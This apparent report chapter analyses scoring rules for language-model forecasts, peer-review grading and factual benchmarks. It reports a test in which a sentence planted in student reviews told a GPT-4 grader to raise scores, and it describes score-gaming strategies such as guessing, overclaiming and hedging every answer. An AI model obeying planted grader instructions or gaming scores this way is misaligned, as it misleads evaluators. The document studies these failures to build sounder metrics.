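If a range is scored by its most favourable value, "50% to 70%" counts as 70% if it rains and 50% if it doesn't, so it beats 60% either way. "0% to 100%" gets a perfect score whatever happens, so this method rewards complete evasion. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) uses this score but compares a range only with rival forecasts that are at least as precise, to avoid that result.

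Scoring a range by its least favourable value rewards overclaiming. A plain 60% beats "50% to 70%" by 0.09 if it rains and by 0.13 if it doesn't, so a forecaster who is unsure of the number scores better by hiding the doubt.

If a range is scored by its midpoint, "60%", "50% to 70%" and "20% to 100%" all get the same score, so a model could widen all its ranges around the same midpoints without changing its score. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013), about a medical expert system, also turned imprecise assessments into exact ones before applying the Brier score. It cites earlier work showing that a program handling a single case should use an average probability and ignore the imprecision around it. That is a good reason to use a single number when only the prediction matters, but it leaves the width of the range unscored.

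An evaluator might try to correct the most favourable score by adding a penalty for width. Seidenfeld and colleagues add the full width. "25% to 75%" then gets 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625 whatever happens, which is worse than the 0.25 for a plain "50%". If the evaluator instead adds only a quarter of the width, "25% to 75%" gets 0.1875, while "50%" and "0% to 100%" both get 0.25. Even a forecaster who knows that a coin is fair would then do best to answer "25% to 75%". The best width therefore depends on the size of the penalty, though it should depend on the evidence.

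### Why no single score works

Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that every such repair fails, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler later proved it under weaker assumptions. The two ends of a range can vary separately, but the score if it rains is only one number. So if small changes in the range make only small changes in the score, some different ranges must get the same score when it rains. Of two such ranges, the first can be whichever does at least as well when it stays dry, and it then does at least as well whatever happens. A forecaster who believes the second range can therefore report the first without getting a worse score.

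Schoenfield's theorem concerns how accurate a belief is, whether or not anyone reports it. The proof also shows what a range's score has to look like. Suppose a scoring rule gives "50% to 70%" a score of 0.16 if it rains. Under the Brier score, exact forecasts run smoothly from 1 for "0%" to 0 for "100%", so one of them must also score 0.16. Here it is "60%", which scores 0.36 if it stays dry. There are three possibilities for the range on a dry day:

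- If it scores less than 0.36, it ties with "60%" in the rain and beats it in the dry, so nobody should ever believe 60%.
- If it scores more than 0.36, "60%" is never worse and sometimes better, so nobody should ever believe the range.
- If it scores exactly 0.36, the range and "60%" are equally accurate whatever happens.

Schoenfield assumes that no set of probabilities is worse than another belief in this way. That leaves only the third possibility. The same argument works for any other starting score, so every range is exactly as accurate as some single probability.

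| Theorem | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Seidenfeld and colleagues | The score is one number and changes smoothly with the report. It is strictly proper for exact forecasts. A forecaster may choose any report that does at least as well as the honest one whatever happens. | No score makes the honest range the only best report. |
| Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler | The score is one number, depends only on the belief and the outcome, and changes smoothly. If one belief is at least as accurate as another whatever happens, anyone who finds the second rational must accept the first. Rational people find only their own belief rational. | These assumptions contradict one another once beliefs can be ranges. |
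| Schoenfield | The score is one number between the best and worst possible scores. It changes smoothly for exact forecasts. No exact probability or range is sometimes worse and never better than another belief. | Some exact probability is always as accurate as the range. |

Small exceptions still don't produce a score that rewards reporting a range honestly. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that allowing infinite scores changes nothing, and that a score with sudden jumps would need them almost everywhere. They also add modest conditions, such as that including less accurate probabilities in a range can't improve its score. Any score that meets these conditions, and lets rational people accept beliefs besides their own, treats a range as one of the values within it. That value can be the midpoint or another, but the width itself doesn't affect the score.

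### Whether the fault lies with the range or the score

Schoenfield concludes that accuracy alone can never require anyone to hold a range. If thin evidence does require one, the reason must be something other than accuracy. Schoenfield also doubts that sets of probabilities describe a real state of mind, and suggests that sometimes there may be no fact about how confident a person is.

According to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, Joyce draws the opposite lesson and gives up the single score, because a belief without an exact value need not be an exact distance from the truth. "50% to 70%" would then have all the scores from 0.09 to 0.25 if it rains. Schoenfield also argues against this view, for ranges centred on 50%. By symmetry, "5% to 95%" and "50%" are each as accurate when a coin lands heads as when it lands tails. If one of the two were more accurate for heads, it would also be more accurate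 for tails, and nobody should ever hold the other. So neither can be more accurate, even if accuracy isn't a number. This argument assumes that heads and tails matter equally, which is hard to deny for a coin.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler object that Joyce's reason for abandoning numerical scores would apply to exact beliefs too. Someone with exact beliefs who is right about Seattle's climate and wrong about German geography has no obvious overall accuracy either. Abandoning numerical scores would also undermine many of philosophers' arguments from accuracy, including arguments that beliefs should obey the laws of probability. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would rather give up the assumption that rational people find only their own belief rational. In their view, the width of a range reflects how much evidence a person has, which is separate from accuracy. Someone who has tossed a coin dozens of times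 and judged it fair has better evidence than someone who has never seen it, but their beliefs about the next toss may be equally accurate.

This is the most useful of the three positions for scoring language models, because it suggests measuring the probability and the width of the range separately. The evaluator can score an exact probability with the Brier score and test the width in another way, for instance by supplying more evidence and asking again. If a coin lands heads ten times in a row, a model with conclusive evidence that the coin is fair should keep its probability of heads at 50%, while a model with almost no evidence about the coin should raise it a lot.

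Urbaniak accepts Schoenfield's theorem but argues that it covers an artificially narrow set of claims. When people also have beliefs about frequencies, such as how often the coin will land heads in a thousand tosses, those with exact probabilities can be less accurate. This objection is strongest against someone who says 50% for every toss and therefore expects about 500 heads. But someone with exact probabilities could instead reflect the thin evidence by spreading probability over all the frequencies from 5% to 95%, and still give 50% for the first toss without using a range.

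Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield raise a different problem in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*. If a range and an exact probability are equally accurate, the standard approach lets a person switch between them without new evidence. Their alternative, based on educated guesses, never allows an arbitrary move from an exact belief to a range, though it can allow the reverse. Under this rule, a model could not change its answer from 60% to "50% to 70%" without a reason, but it might be allowed to change from the range to 60%. According to *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, the case for ranges depends on both how accuracy is measured and how decisions are made when probabilities are imprecise, and only some combinations support using ranges.

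### Scoring each end separately

The theorems rule out using a single score for the whole range, but Seidenfeld and colleagues found a way to use two. Their method works for a cautious forecaster, who judges each report by its worst expected score over the probabilities in the range.

The first score is the Brier score of the lower end, plus 1 if it stays dry. The extra point makes dry weather the worse outcome, so a forecaster who believes "50% to 70%" and assumes the worst judges every report as if the chance of rain were 50%, and reports 50% as the lower end. The second score is the Brier score of the upper end, plus 1 if it rains. Rain is now the worse outcome, so the forecaster takes its chance to be 70% and reports that as the upper end.

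The evaluator can't add the two scores. Adding them would give a forecaster who knows nothing a total of 2 for the honest answer "0% to 100%", whatever happens, and 1.5 for "50%". The evaluator can use the second score only to break ties in the first. Most training methods need a single reward, so developers could not easily use this scheme to train a model.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, consider a cautious forecaster that has a range of probabilities but can give only one number under the ordinary Brier score. They show that it answers 50% if its range contains 50%, and otherwise gives the end of the range nearest to 50%. Forecasters with ranges of "50% to 70%" and "10% to 90%" therefore both answer 50%.

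The same paper shows how to recover the whole belief. For any strictly proper score, the evaluator collects every forecast that would be best under at least one probability the forecaster accepts. These forecasts match the belief exactly, even if it has gaps, as with the coin from the factory. An evaluator could ask a model for every number it would be willing to submit. An honest model would reveal its range this way, but only the number it finally submits is scored, so the score gives it no reason to list the others.

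### Scores for a cautious user

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that evaluating a range requires knowing how someone will use it and what kind of process produces the outcomes. In their approach, a user receives the range and takes the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. The forecast's score is the loss the user then suffers. The outcomes can come from a mixture of sources with different probabilities, like coins with different biases, and the evaluator judges the forecaster by its highest expected loss on any one source.

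Calibration and good scores are compatible goals for exact forecasts, but Fröhlich and Williamson found that when forecasts are ranges, the one with the best score is not necessarily calibrated.

For example, suppose that half the towns in a region have a 50% chance of rain and half have a 70% chance, and the forecaster can't tell which are which. If the loss is the Brier score, a forecast of "50%" has an expected score of 0.25 in both kinds of town. Any other single number scores worse where the chance is 50% ("60%" gets 0.26 there), so "50%" has the best worst-case score. A cautious user who hears "50% to 70%" will also act on 50%, so the range gets the same score. But "50%" is badly calibrated, because it rains 60% of the time across the region.

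The range is useful when the forecaster doesn't know what the user stands to lose, as Fröhlich and Williamson also point out. Suppose another user in the region has to decide whether to cover a building site. The loss is 0.55 for covering it on a dry day and 0.45 for leaving it open in the rain, so covering is better when the probability of rain is above 55%. If told "50%", this user leaves the site open and has an expected loss of 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315 in the wetter towns. If told "50% to 70%", a cautious user compares the worst cases, which are 0.315 for leaving the site open and 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 for covering it, and decides to cover it. Under the Brier score, the forecaster had no reason to report the upper end of the range, which changed this decision.

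### Drawing the user's rule at random

Fröhlich and Williamson consider only cautious users. Singh and colleagues allow other rules for acting on a range, such as averaging over it, and study what happens if the user tells the forecaster which rule they will use.

Without any such message, they reach an even stronger impossibility result than the earlier ones. They require an honest report to do at least as well as any other under every probability that the forecaster accepts. A forecaster who knows nothing accepts every probability of rain, including 0% and 100%, so "0% to 100%" must score at least as well as "60%" whether or not it rains. But a forecaster who believes the probability is exactly 60% must expect "60%" to score at least as well as "0% to 100%". Both conditions can hold only if the two answers always get the same score. The argument extends to other reports, so every forecast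 must get the same score, which makes the score useless.

Announcing a rule helps because the forecaster can then use it to weigh the probabilities in its own range. If the user will act on the midpoint, the forecaster can judge its reports by the midpoint too, and an honest range is then one of the best answers. But if that range is 50% to 70%, a plain "60%" is equally good, because the user would act the same way. Singh and colleagues prove that such ties occur under any fixed rule that respects unanimity, meaning that it never ranks one option above another that is better under every probability in the range.

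They solve this by keeping the exact rule secret until the forecaster has answered. For example, the rule could be "use the lower end" or "use the upper end".

1. The user announces both rules and says that a fair coin will decide between them.
2. The forecaster reports a range.
3. The user tosses the coin, acts on the chosen end, and gives the forecaster the Brier score for that number.

The forecaster believes the chance of rain is "50% to 70%". It applies the same rule to its own belief, taking the chance to be 50% when the lower end comes up and 70% when the upper end does. The table gives its expected scores.

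| Report | Lower end drawn | Upper end drawn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 0.25 | 0.21 | **0.23** |
| 60% | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0% to 100% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Each end now has a chance of counting, so misreporting either one makes the average score worse. Singh and colleagues draw from all the weighted averages of the two ends, but for a single yes-or-no event the two ends are enough. In their simulation with a belief of "40% to 60%", the honest range was the only best report when they drew the weights at random, but with fixed equal weights, "50%" did just as well.

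The weak point is the forecaster's changing view of the weather. The coin toss has no effect on whether it rains, yet the forecaster uses 50% after one result and 70% after the other. Whatever the weather does, the average score over the two results is

(midpoint − outcome)² + (half the width)².

"50% to 70%" therefore gets an average score of 0.17 if it rains and 0.37 if it stays dry, while "60%" gets 0.16 and 0.36. The range is worse by 0.01 in both cases, so a forecaster that always used the middle of its own range would answer "60%" instead. Reporting the range honestly is the best strategy only for a forecaster that has no fixed way of choosing a number from its range and adopts whichever rule the user draws.

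Singh and colleagues make this assumption, which may be reasonable for an expert advising a client. But a model trained with reinforcement learning on this score would learn to shrink every range to a single number, because that improves its average score.

A benchmark that only tests models could still use the mechanism, but its prompt would have to state the possible rules and their odds, and the evaluator would have to draw the rule after the model answered. Every range would need two ends, so "at least 50%" would become "50% to 100%". The score would also have to distinguish between all probabilities, as the Brier score does. A score based only on the city's 60% threshold for its fireworks would treat "65% to 95%" and "70% to 80%" alike.

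The evaluator would also have to instruct the model to judge its own range by whichever rule came up, and couldn't tell from the scores whether it had. A model that ignored this instruction and gave only midpoints would rank above an equally well-informed model that followed it. With ranges 20 points wide, the difference in score would be 0.01, nearly a third of the best Claude model's advantage over the base rate on the Polymarket questions. Ranking models by their midpoints would remove this difference, but it would also remove the incentive to report the ends truthfully.

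## Peer reviews scored by direction

If 90% of the bills that reach a final vote pass, someone who always answers "it will pass" is right 90% of the time without knowing anything about any particular bill. Some real knowledge also doesn't improve the hit rate, the share of directions that are correct. For example, a forecaster who learns that one bill's chance of passing has dropped from 90% to 60% still does best to answer "it will pass".

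Meteorologists met this problem in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published forecasts of whether conditions in 18 districts favoured tornadoes. Finley was right 96.6% of the time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out a "serious fallacy", since anyone who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, adds that Finley could have raised the 96.6% to 97.4% by withdrawing about half of the tornado forecasts at random.

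*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) lists several recent tests of language models' forecasting that still score answers by hit rate. It objects that future events are partly random, so a forecast needs a probability. But some answers give only a direction, and an evaluator can score those without rewarding knowledge of the base rate.

### Paying more for surprising answers

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, studied peer grading, in which students review each other's homework and teaching staff then grade the reviews. Their rule needs only one of three answers about each point: the probability is above the base rate m, it is below m, or nothing. Higher scores are better here. If m is at most 1/2 and the outcome is 1 or 0, the scores are

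above: 1/2 + (outcome − m) / (2(1 − m)),

below: 1/2 − (outcome − m) / (2(1 − m)),

and 1/2 for saying nothing. If m is more than 1/2, the divisor is 2m instead.

Suppose 20% of the proofs submitted for an assignment lack a base case, the first step of a proof by induction. The last column gives the expected score for a student who knows this rate but hasn't read the proof.

| Answer about a missing base case | Missing | Not missing | Expected score without reading |
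|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | 1 | 0.375 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5 |
| Below 20% | 0 | 0.625 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Spotting the rare mistake scores 1, while correctly saying that the proof doesn't have it scores only 0.625. A student who hasn't read the proof has an expected score of 0.5 whichever answer they give. So does someone who predicts that every bill will pass. With a base rate of 90%, "above" scores 0.556 when a bill passes and 0 when it fails, so the average is 0.5.

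A student who believes the probability is p and names the side of the base rate m that p is on expects a score of 1/2 + |p − m| / (2(1 − m)). The graph of this expected score against p is a V with its lowest point at m, so researchers call the rule V-shaped. The rule is the threshold penalty from the first section with the threshold set at m, apart from its scale and a term that depends only on the outcome.

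If "favourable" counts as "above" and "unfavourable" as "below", the rule reverses the ranking of the tornado forecasts.

| Forecasts | Hit rate | V-shaped score |
|---|---|---|
| Finley's | 96.6% | 0.510 |
| Half of the tornado forecasts withdrawn at random | 97.4% | 0.505 |
| Always "no tornado" | 98.2% | 0.500 |

The differences are small because tornadoes were rare, and even a perfect forecaster would have scored 0.518. Over a whole record, the V-shaped score equals 1/2 + m(H − F), where H is the share of events that the forecaster predicted and F is the share of non-events that were false alarms. In 1884, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed H − F as a measure of Finley's success. Balanced accuracy is H − F on another scale. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) reports it because lopsided outcomes can make error rates look low.

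H − F is also the two-category Gerrity score, which rewards a weather service for warning whenever an event is more likely than usual. That incentive does no harm here, because "above the base rate" means only that the event is more likely than usual.

### An incentive to read

Li, Hartline and colleagues chose the V-shaped rule to make students read the work. Among proper rules with scores between 0 and 1, it gives the largest expected gain from reading. If reading the proof moves a student's belief from 20% to either 10% or 30%, with equal probability, the expected V-shaped score rises by 0.0625, while the expected Brier score improves by only 0.01.

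When there are many points to review, averaging the scores reduces the reward for reading. Suppose there are ten points, each with a base rate of 50%, and reading has a 10% chance of revealing the truth about each. Reading then raises the expected average score by only 0.05. Scoring the student only on the point they feel surest about increases the expected gain to 0.33, because they have a 65% chance of learning the truth about at least one point. Li, Hartline and colleagues prove that this method always achieves at least an eighth of the greatest possible incentive, while averaging can do far worse. However, a student who has found one mistake gains nothing by mentioning another, so the method encourages reading more than it encourages full reviews.

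### ElicitationGPT

Students write their reviews in ordinary sentences, so the directions have to be extracted from the text. *Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) uses GPT-4 to do this.

1. GPT-4 reads the instructor's reviews of several submissions for one assignment and lists the points they raise, such as whether the base case is correct.
2. It marks whether each instructor review agrees or disagrees with each point. The share that agree becomes the point's base rate. If the instructor doesn't mention a point, that counts as agreement.
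3. It marks the student's review as "agree", "disagree" or "no comment" on each point.
4. A scoring rule compares the student's answers with the instructor's. "No comment" counts as the base rate.

The language model therefore never judges how good a review is. At least one version of the paper misprints the V-shaped rule, with 3/4 and 1/4 in place of 1/2. Under the misprinted rule, with a base rate of 20%, a student could expect to score 0.75 by saying "below" without reading anything. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule with 1/2, which passes the check above.

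Wu and Hartline tried the method on 628 reviews from three university classes. They ranked the students by their average score over the term and compared the ranking with their overall course grades. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column uses only the two topics with the most points, which leaves out side issues.

| Class | Students | Instructor's scores for the reviews | GPT-4 grading directly | V-shaped, all points | V-shaped, two topics |
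|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 1 | 23 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Algorithms 2 | 24 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Mechanism design | 12 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The two-topic version's scores correlated with course grades better than the instructor's scores did in every class, even though course grades partly depend on peer grading. With so few students, chance could explain the differences, and this was one of four versions Wu and Hartline tried. The two-topic version's scores had correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 with the instructor's. Direct grading by GPT-4 correlated better with the instructor's scores in both algorithms classes (0.84 and 0.73) but worse in mechanism design (0.43).

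Direct grading was also easy to manipulate. When Wu and Hartline added a sentence to each review telling the grader to give a slightly higher score, scores rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the prompt had warned GPT-4 about such tricks. With ElicitationGPT, a student who hasn't read the submission can't expect to score higher than "I don't know" would, whatever they write. Even if GPT-4 misreads the text as the student intended, it still produces a list of directions, and no fixed list scores better on average than the base rate.

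### Reviewers who are only partly sure

This guarantee doesn't stop students from bluffing. A student who knows nothing has an expected score of 0.5 whether they invent a criticism or say nothing, so a student who needs a lucky high score might as well invent one.

Wu and Hartline's proof that honesty gives a reviewer the best expected score assumes that the reviewer either knows the truth about a point or knows nothing beyond the base rate. They think this fits peer grading because students support their comments with evidence from the homework. The assumption is reasonable for a missing base case, which a careful reader will notice, but it doesn't fit most forecasts well.

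Without this assumption, the scoring can reward overclaiming. Suppose a student thinks there is a 25% chance that the base case is missing, when 20% of proofs lack one. If the student writes "the base case is missing", GPT-4 marks this as agreement that it is missing, and the expected score is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.375 = 0.531. Saying nothing scores 0.5, and writing "the base case is fine" has an expected score of 0.469. The student therefore gets the highest expected score by reporting a mistake they think is probably not there. A language model trained on this score could learn to assert rare events whenever they seemed slightly more likely than usual.

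The sentence misstates the belief behind it, even though the direction is honest. An evaluator can avoid this by asking for the direction in words that mean only that, such as "more likely than usual", or by using several categories with boundaries, as weather warnings do. Lu and colleagues note that "the base case is likely correct" might mean 70%, but they keep only three answers because the reviews in their data either took a firm position on a point or gave no information about it.

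### Fitting the rule to instructors' grades

A proper rule can still score reviews differently from teachers, so Lu and colleagues searched for the proper rule that best reproduces the instructor's grades. Each point has six scores, one for each combination of the student's three possible answers and the two possible truths. They allowed only scores under which a student who knows the truth does best to state it and a student who knows nothing does best to say so. Admitting ignorance can even be strictly better than guessing, which would remove the incentive to bluff.

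They used 516 reviews from two algorithms classes, graded from 0 to 10.

| Rule | Mean squared error | Correlation with instructor's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted proper rule | 1.73 | 0.72 |
| Same grade for every review | 3.74 | none |
| V-shaped, averaged over points | 9.54 | 0.29 |
| V-shaped, surest point only | 18.36 | 0.21 |

The V-shaped rules were not designed to reproduce grades out of ten, so the correlations are the fairer comparison. Each assignment had only 23 or 24 reviews, and with six points the fitted rule already has more scores to set than that. A good fit to those reviews would be weak evidence that the rule would fit new ones.

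In one assignment, the fitted scores depended on what students said about correctness but hardly at all on what they said about clarity. This matches what instructors care about, but it gives students little reason to comment honestly on clarity.

### Tests with rewritten answers

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewriting peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions can raise their scores without adding information. Some rewrites only rephrased the text, some hedged every claim ("the method is effective" became "the method may have some merit"), and some exaggerated every claim ("a reasonable approach" became "a groundbreaking contribution").

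Language models that graded the texts directly agreed best with human ratings, but rewriting a text significantly raised the score they gave it in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, depending on the model. The best alternative breaks a reference review into statements and asks a language model whether the text supports each one. The score is the share of these statements that the text supports, minus the share it supports from reviews of other submissions. A text that supports 60% of the statements in the reference review and 40% of those in the other reviews scores 0.2. Vague praise that would suit any submission gains nothing, much like always answering "yes" under the V-shaped rule.

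None of the 30 tests significantly raised this score. The table shows the average changes for Wu and Hartline's peer reviews, in standard deviations.

| Grader | Rephrased | Hedged | Exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.14 | +0.16 | +0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.09 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.52 | +0.74 | +0.52 |
| Statement-by-statement score | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.00 |

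Hedging and exaggerating raised most direct graders' scores about as much as rephrasing did. These graders seem to have rewarded the polish that comes with any rewrite more than timid or bold claims. None of the three kinds of rewrite raised the statement-by-statement score much. That score also barely distinguished between them, because it measures only whether a text supports a statement, not how strongly. Training a model on it would therefore do little to encourage hedging, exaggeration or the right amount of confidence.

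Despite this resistance, the statement-by-statement score correlated less well with human ratings (0.20 to 0.47) than the best direct grader on each set of texts (0.32 to 0.63). Xu and colleagues also used a fixed list of rewrites, and they warn that a model trained against a score may find others.

### Choosing the reference point

Even a perfectly extracted direction leaves out how far the probability is from the reference point. If that point is 50%, forecasters who believe 51% and 99% both answer "above" and get the same score for the same outcome. *ForecastGym* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, counts how often a forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. The counts were nearly equal for Claude Sonnet 5 (223) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (219). But the published averages imply Brier scores (lower is better) of about 0.246 for Claude and 0.223 for Gemini, so Claude's probabilities were clearly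 less accurate.

For weaker models, a direction can be more informative than a number. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) tested whether models could tell which way a piece of news should move a forecast. One small model chose the correct direction about 49% of the time when asked directly for "up", "down" or "still", but only 34% of the time when the researchers inferred the direction from the probabilities it gave before and after the news. Always giving the most common of the three correct answers would be right at least a third of the time, so 34% doesn't show skill. How good 49% is depends on how often each answer was correct.

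The reference point in that test was the earlier forecast, whereas for "it will probably rise" it is the current value. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) scores whether a model correctly predicts the direction of market moves after an economic announcement, and gives more weight to bigger events. This suits a trader, whose profit depends on both the direction and the size of the move, but it can change the best answer. Suppose a price has a 60% chance of falling by 1% and a 40% chance of rising by 3%. "Fall" is the better answer under a plain hit rate, but "rise" is better if each case is weighted by the size of the move. A model that answers "it will probably fall" would then score worse on average, even though it is right about the probabilities.

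"More likely than not" has a reference point of 50%, whatever the base rate is. At m = 0.5, the V-shaped rule gives 1 for a correct direction and 0 for a wrong one, so the average score is the hit rate. The hit rate is therefore a proper score for "more likely than not", but it doesn't show whether the speaker knows more than the base rate. To find that out, the evaluator has to compare it with the hit rate of someone who always gives the more common answer.

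Scoring "probably not" against the base rate would penalize honest answers. Suppose 20% of bills of some kind pass, and a model gives one of them a 40% chance. The model can truthfully say "probably not", but an evaluator who reads that as "below 20%" gives it an expected score of 0.375, while "above 20%" would have earned 0.625. The evaluator should therefore put the reference point in the question, for example by asking whether this bill's chance of passing is above the 20% average.

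The base rate used for scoring also has to be accurate, or a model can gain from the error. If 30% of such bills actually pass, a model with no other information can score 0.5625 on average by always answering "above 20%". Li, Hartline and colleagues show that an error of 10 percentage points in the base rate reduces the incentive to learn more by at most 0.3, and an error of one point reduces it by at most 0.03. An evaluator with a long record of similar events can usually estimate the base rate closely enough, but an unusual event may have no such record.

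## Factual benchmarks: abstentions, hedged guesses and coarse answers

Most tests of factual knowledge also use a hit rate, the share of questions a model answers correctly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this teaches models to guess. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

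"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces invented answers first to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the paper predicts that the resulting model will invent an answer for at least a fifth of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but the paper argues that it often doesn't because the benchmarks developers compete on give that answer no credit.

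### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A model that sometimes answers "I don't know" will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Giving the models a search engine doesn't change this, because guessing still raises the average score whenever the search fails.

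Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model marks answers from 1 to 10. Even there, the marking guide suggests that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with invented facts.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still earns 0. Answering then pays only if

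p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t.

| Threshold t | Points lost for an error | Expected points for a guess that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering pay above 67%.)

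This is in effect the threshold penalty from the first section, with a wrong answer counted as a false alarm and a withheld right answer as a miss. Like any single threshold, t = 75% can't distinguish a model that is 76% sure from one that is 99% sure.

An evaluator can recover some of that detail by asking the same questions at several thresholds. Kalai and colleagues suggest doing this to check whether a model's answers match its confidence. If the evaluator multiplies the points at each threshold t by 1 − t and averages over evenly spaced thresholds, the model has approximately the same incentives as under the Brier score, without having to state a probability.

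Many human exams and some earlier tests of language models have deducted points for errors. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is to state the threshold in the question. They do this because the right penalty depends on the harm an error would do, which varies between users, and developers are unlikely to agree on one. Stating a threshold, even an arbitrary one, gives every model the same task. Without it, a model that often abstains and one that often guesses can each be best under some penalty, and the ranking depends on a choice that was not in the instructions.

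### What graders do with "I think it was 1912"

When a benchmark scores right answers, wrong answers and abstentions differently, the grader still has to decide which of the three a hedged answer is. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, uses a language model as the grader. Its grading prompt counts a hedged answer as correct if it contains the right fact and nothing that contradicts it, and as incorrect if the fact it gives is wrong. "I think it is 1912, but I'm not sure" therefore gets the same grade as "1912".

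SimpleQA's grading is consistent and neither rewards nor penalizes hedging, but it ignores any information in the hedge. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It states 50 answers plainly and gets 45 of them right, then begins the other 50 with "I think" and gets 15 of those right. A second model gets the same 60 right and never hedges. SimpleQA gives both models the same grades, although a user of the first model could learn to check the hedged answers.

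With an error penalty of 1, both models score 60 − 40 = 20 if the grader ignores hedges. If the grader treats the first model's hedged answers as abstentions, that model scores 45 − 5 = 40. An evaluator can keep the information in the hedges without assigning a number to "I think" by reporting the accuracy of hedged and plain answers separately.

A more lenient rule would be worse than ignoring the hedge. If a grader accepted hedged answers that were right and counted hedged answers that were wrong as abstentions, a hedged guess could gain points but never lose them. A model with a 40% chance of being right would expect 0.4 points from a hedged guess and −0.2 from an unhedged one, so it would do best to hedge every answer.

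*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) closes that loophole differently from SimpleQA. The benchmark, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One example in its grading prompt is a question about which philosopher first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment. The model replies that it isn't aware who did, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, but the grader must mark the question as not attempted, so a model can't gain points by disclaiming knowledge and then listing candidates.

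The grading prompt has no example of a single answer with a mild hedge, so the grader must decide whether "I'm not sure" means the same as "I don't know". This seldom comes up if the models follow the benchmark's instructions to give just the answer or make clear that they don't know it.

Numeric answers are harder to grade. SimpleQA's grading prompt counts "around 100k" and "more than 50k" as not attempted when the right figure is 120k, because they neither confirm nor contradict it. *SimpleQA Verified*, a 2025 revision by researchers at Google, gives the grader an acceptable range around the right figure, which settles how close a single number must be. Neither benchmark gives more credit for a narrow range that contains the right figure than for a wide one.

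Jackson and colleagues add a fourth grade, "partial", for answers that are accurate but at the wrong level of detail. For coal coke's heating value of 24.8 million Btu per ton, "25" is partial. Their examples are not entirely consistent. "28.1 million" is partial for excess detail when the reference answer is 28, but "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is 100 million. For a software version, "1.5" is incorrect when the reference is "1.5.0", so a model that can give only the main version number would do better to abstain.

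### What the hallucination rate leaves out

AA-Omniscience produces three main figures from these grades. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. The index, now called the net score, is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so an error costs 1 point and the threshold is 50%. The "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer:

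wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted).

A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer in half of the cases where it failed to give the right one, not that half of all its answers are wrong.

GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% in November 2026, although Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it second among all models for accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% in late October. At about the same time, the two lowest rates on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

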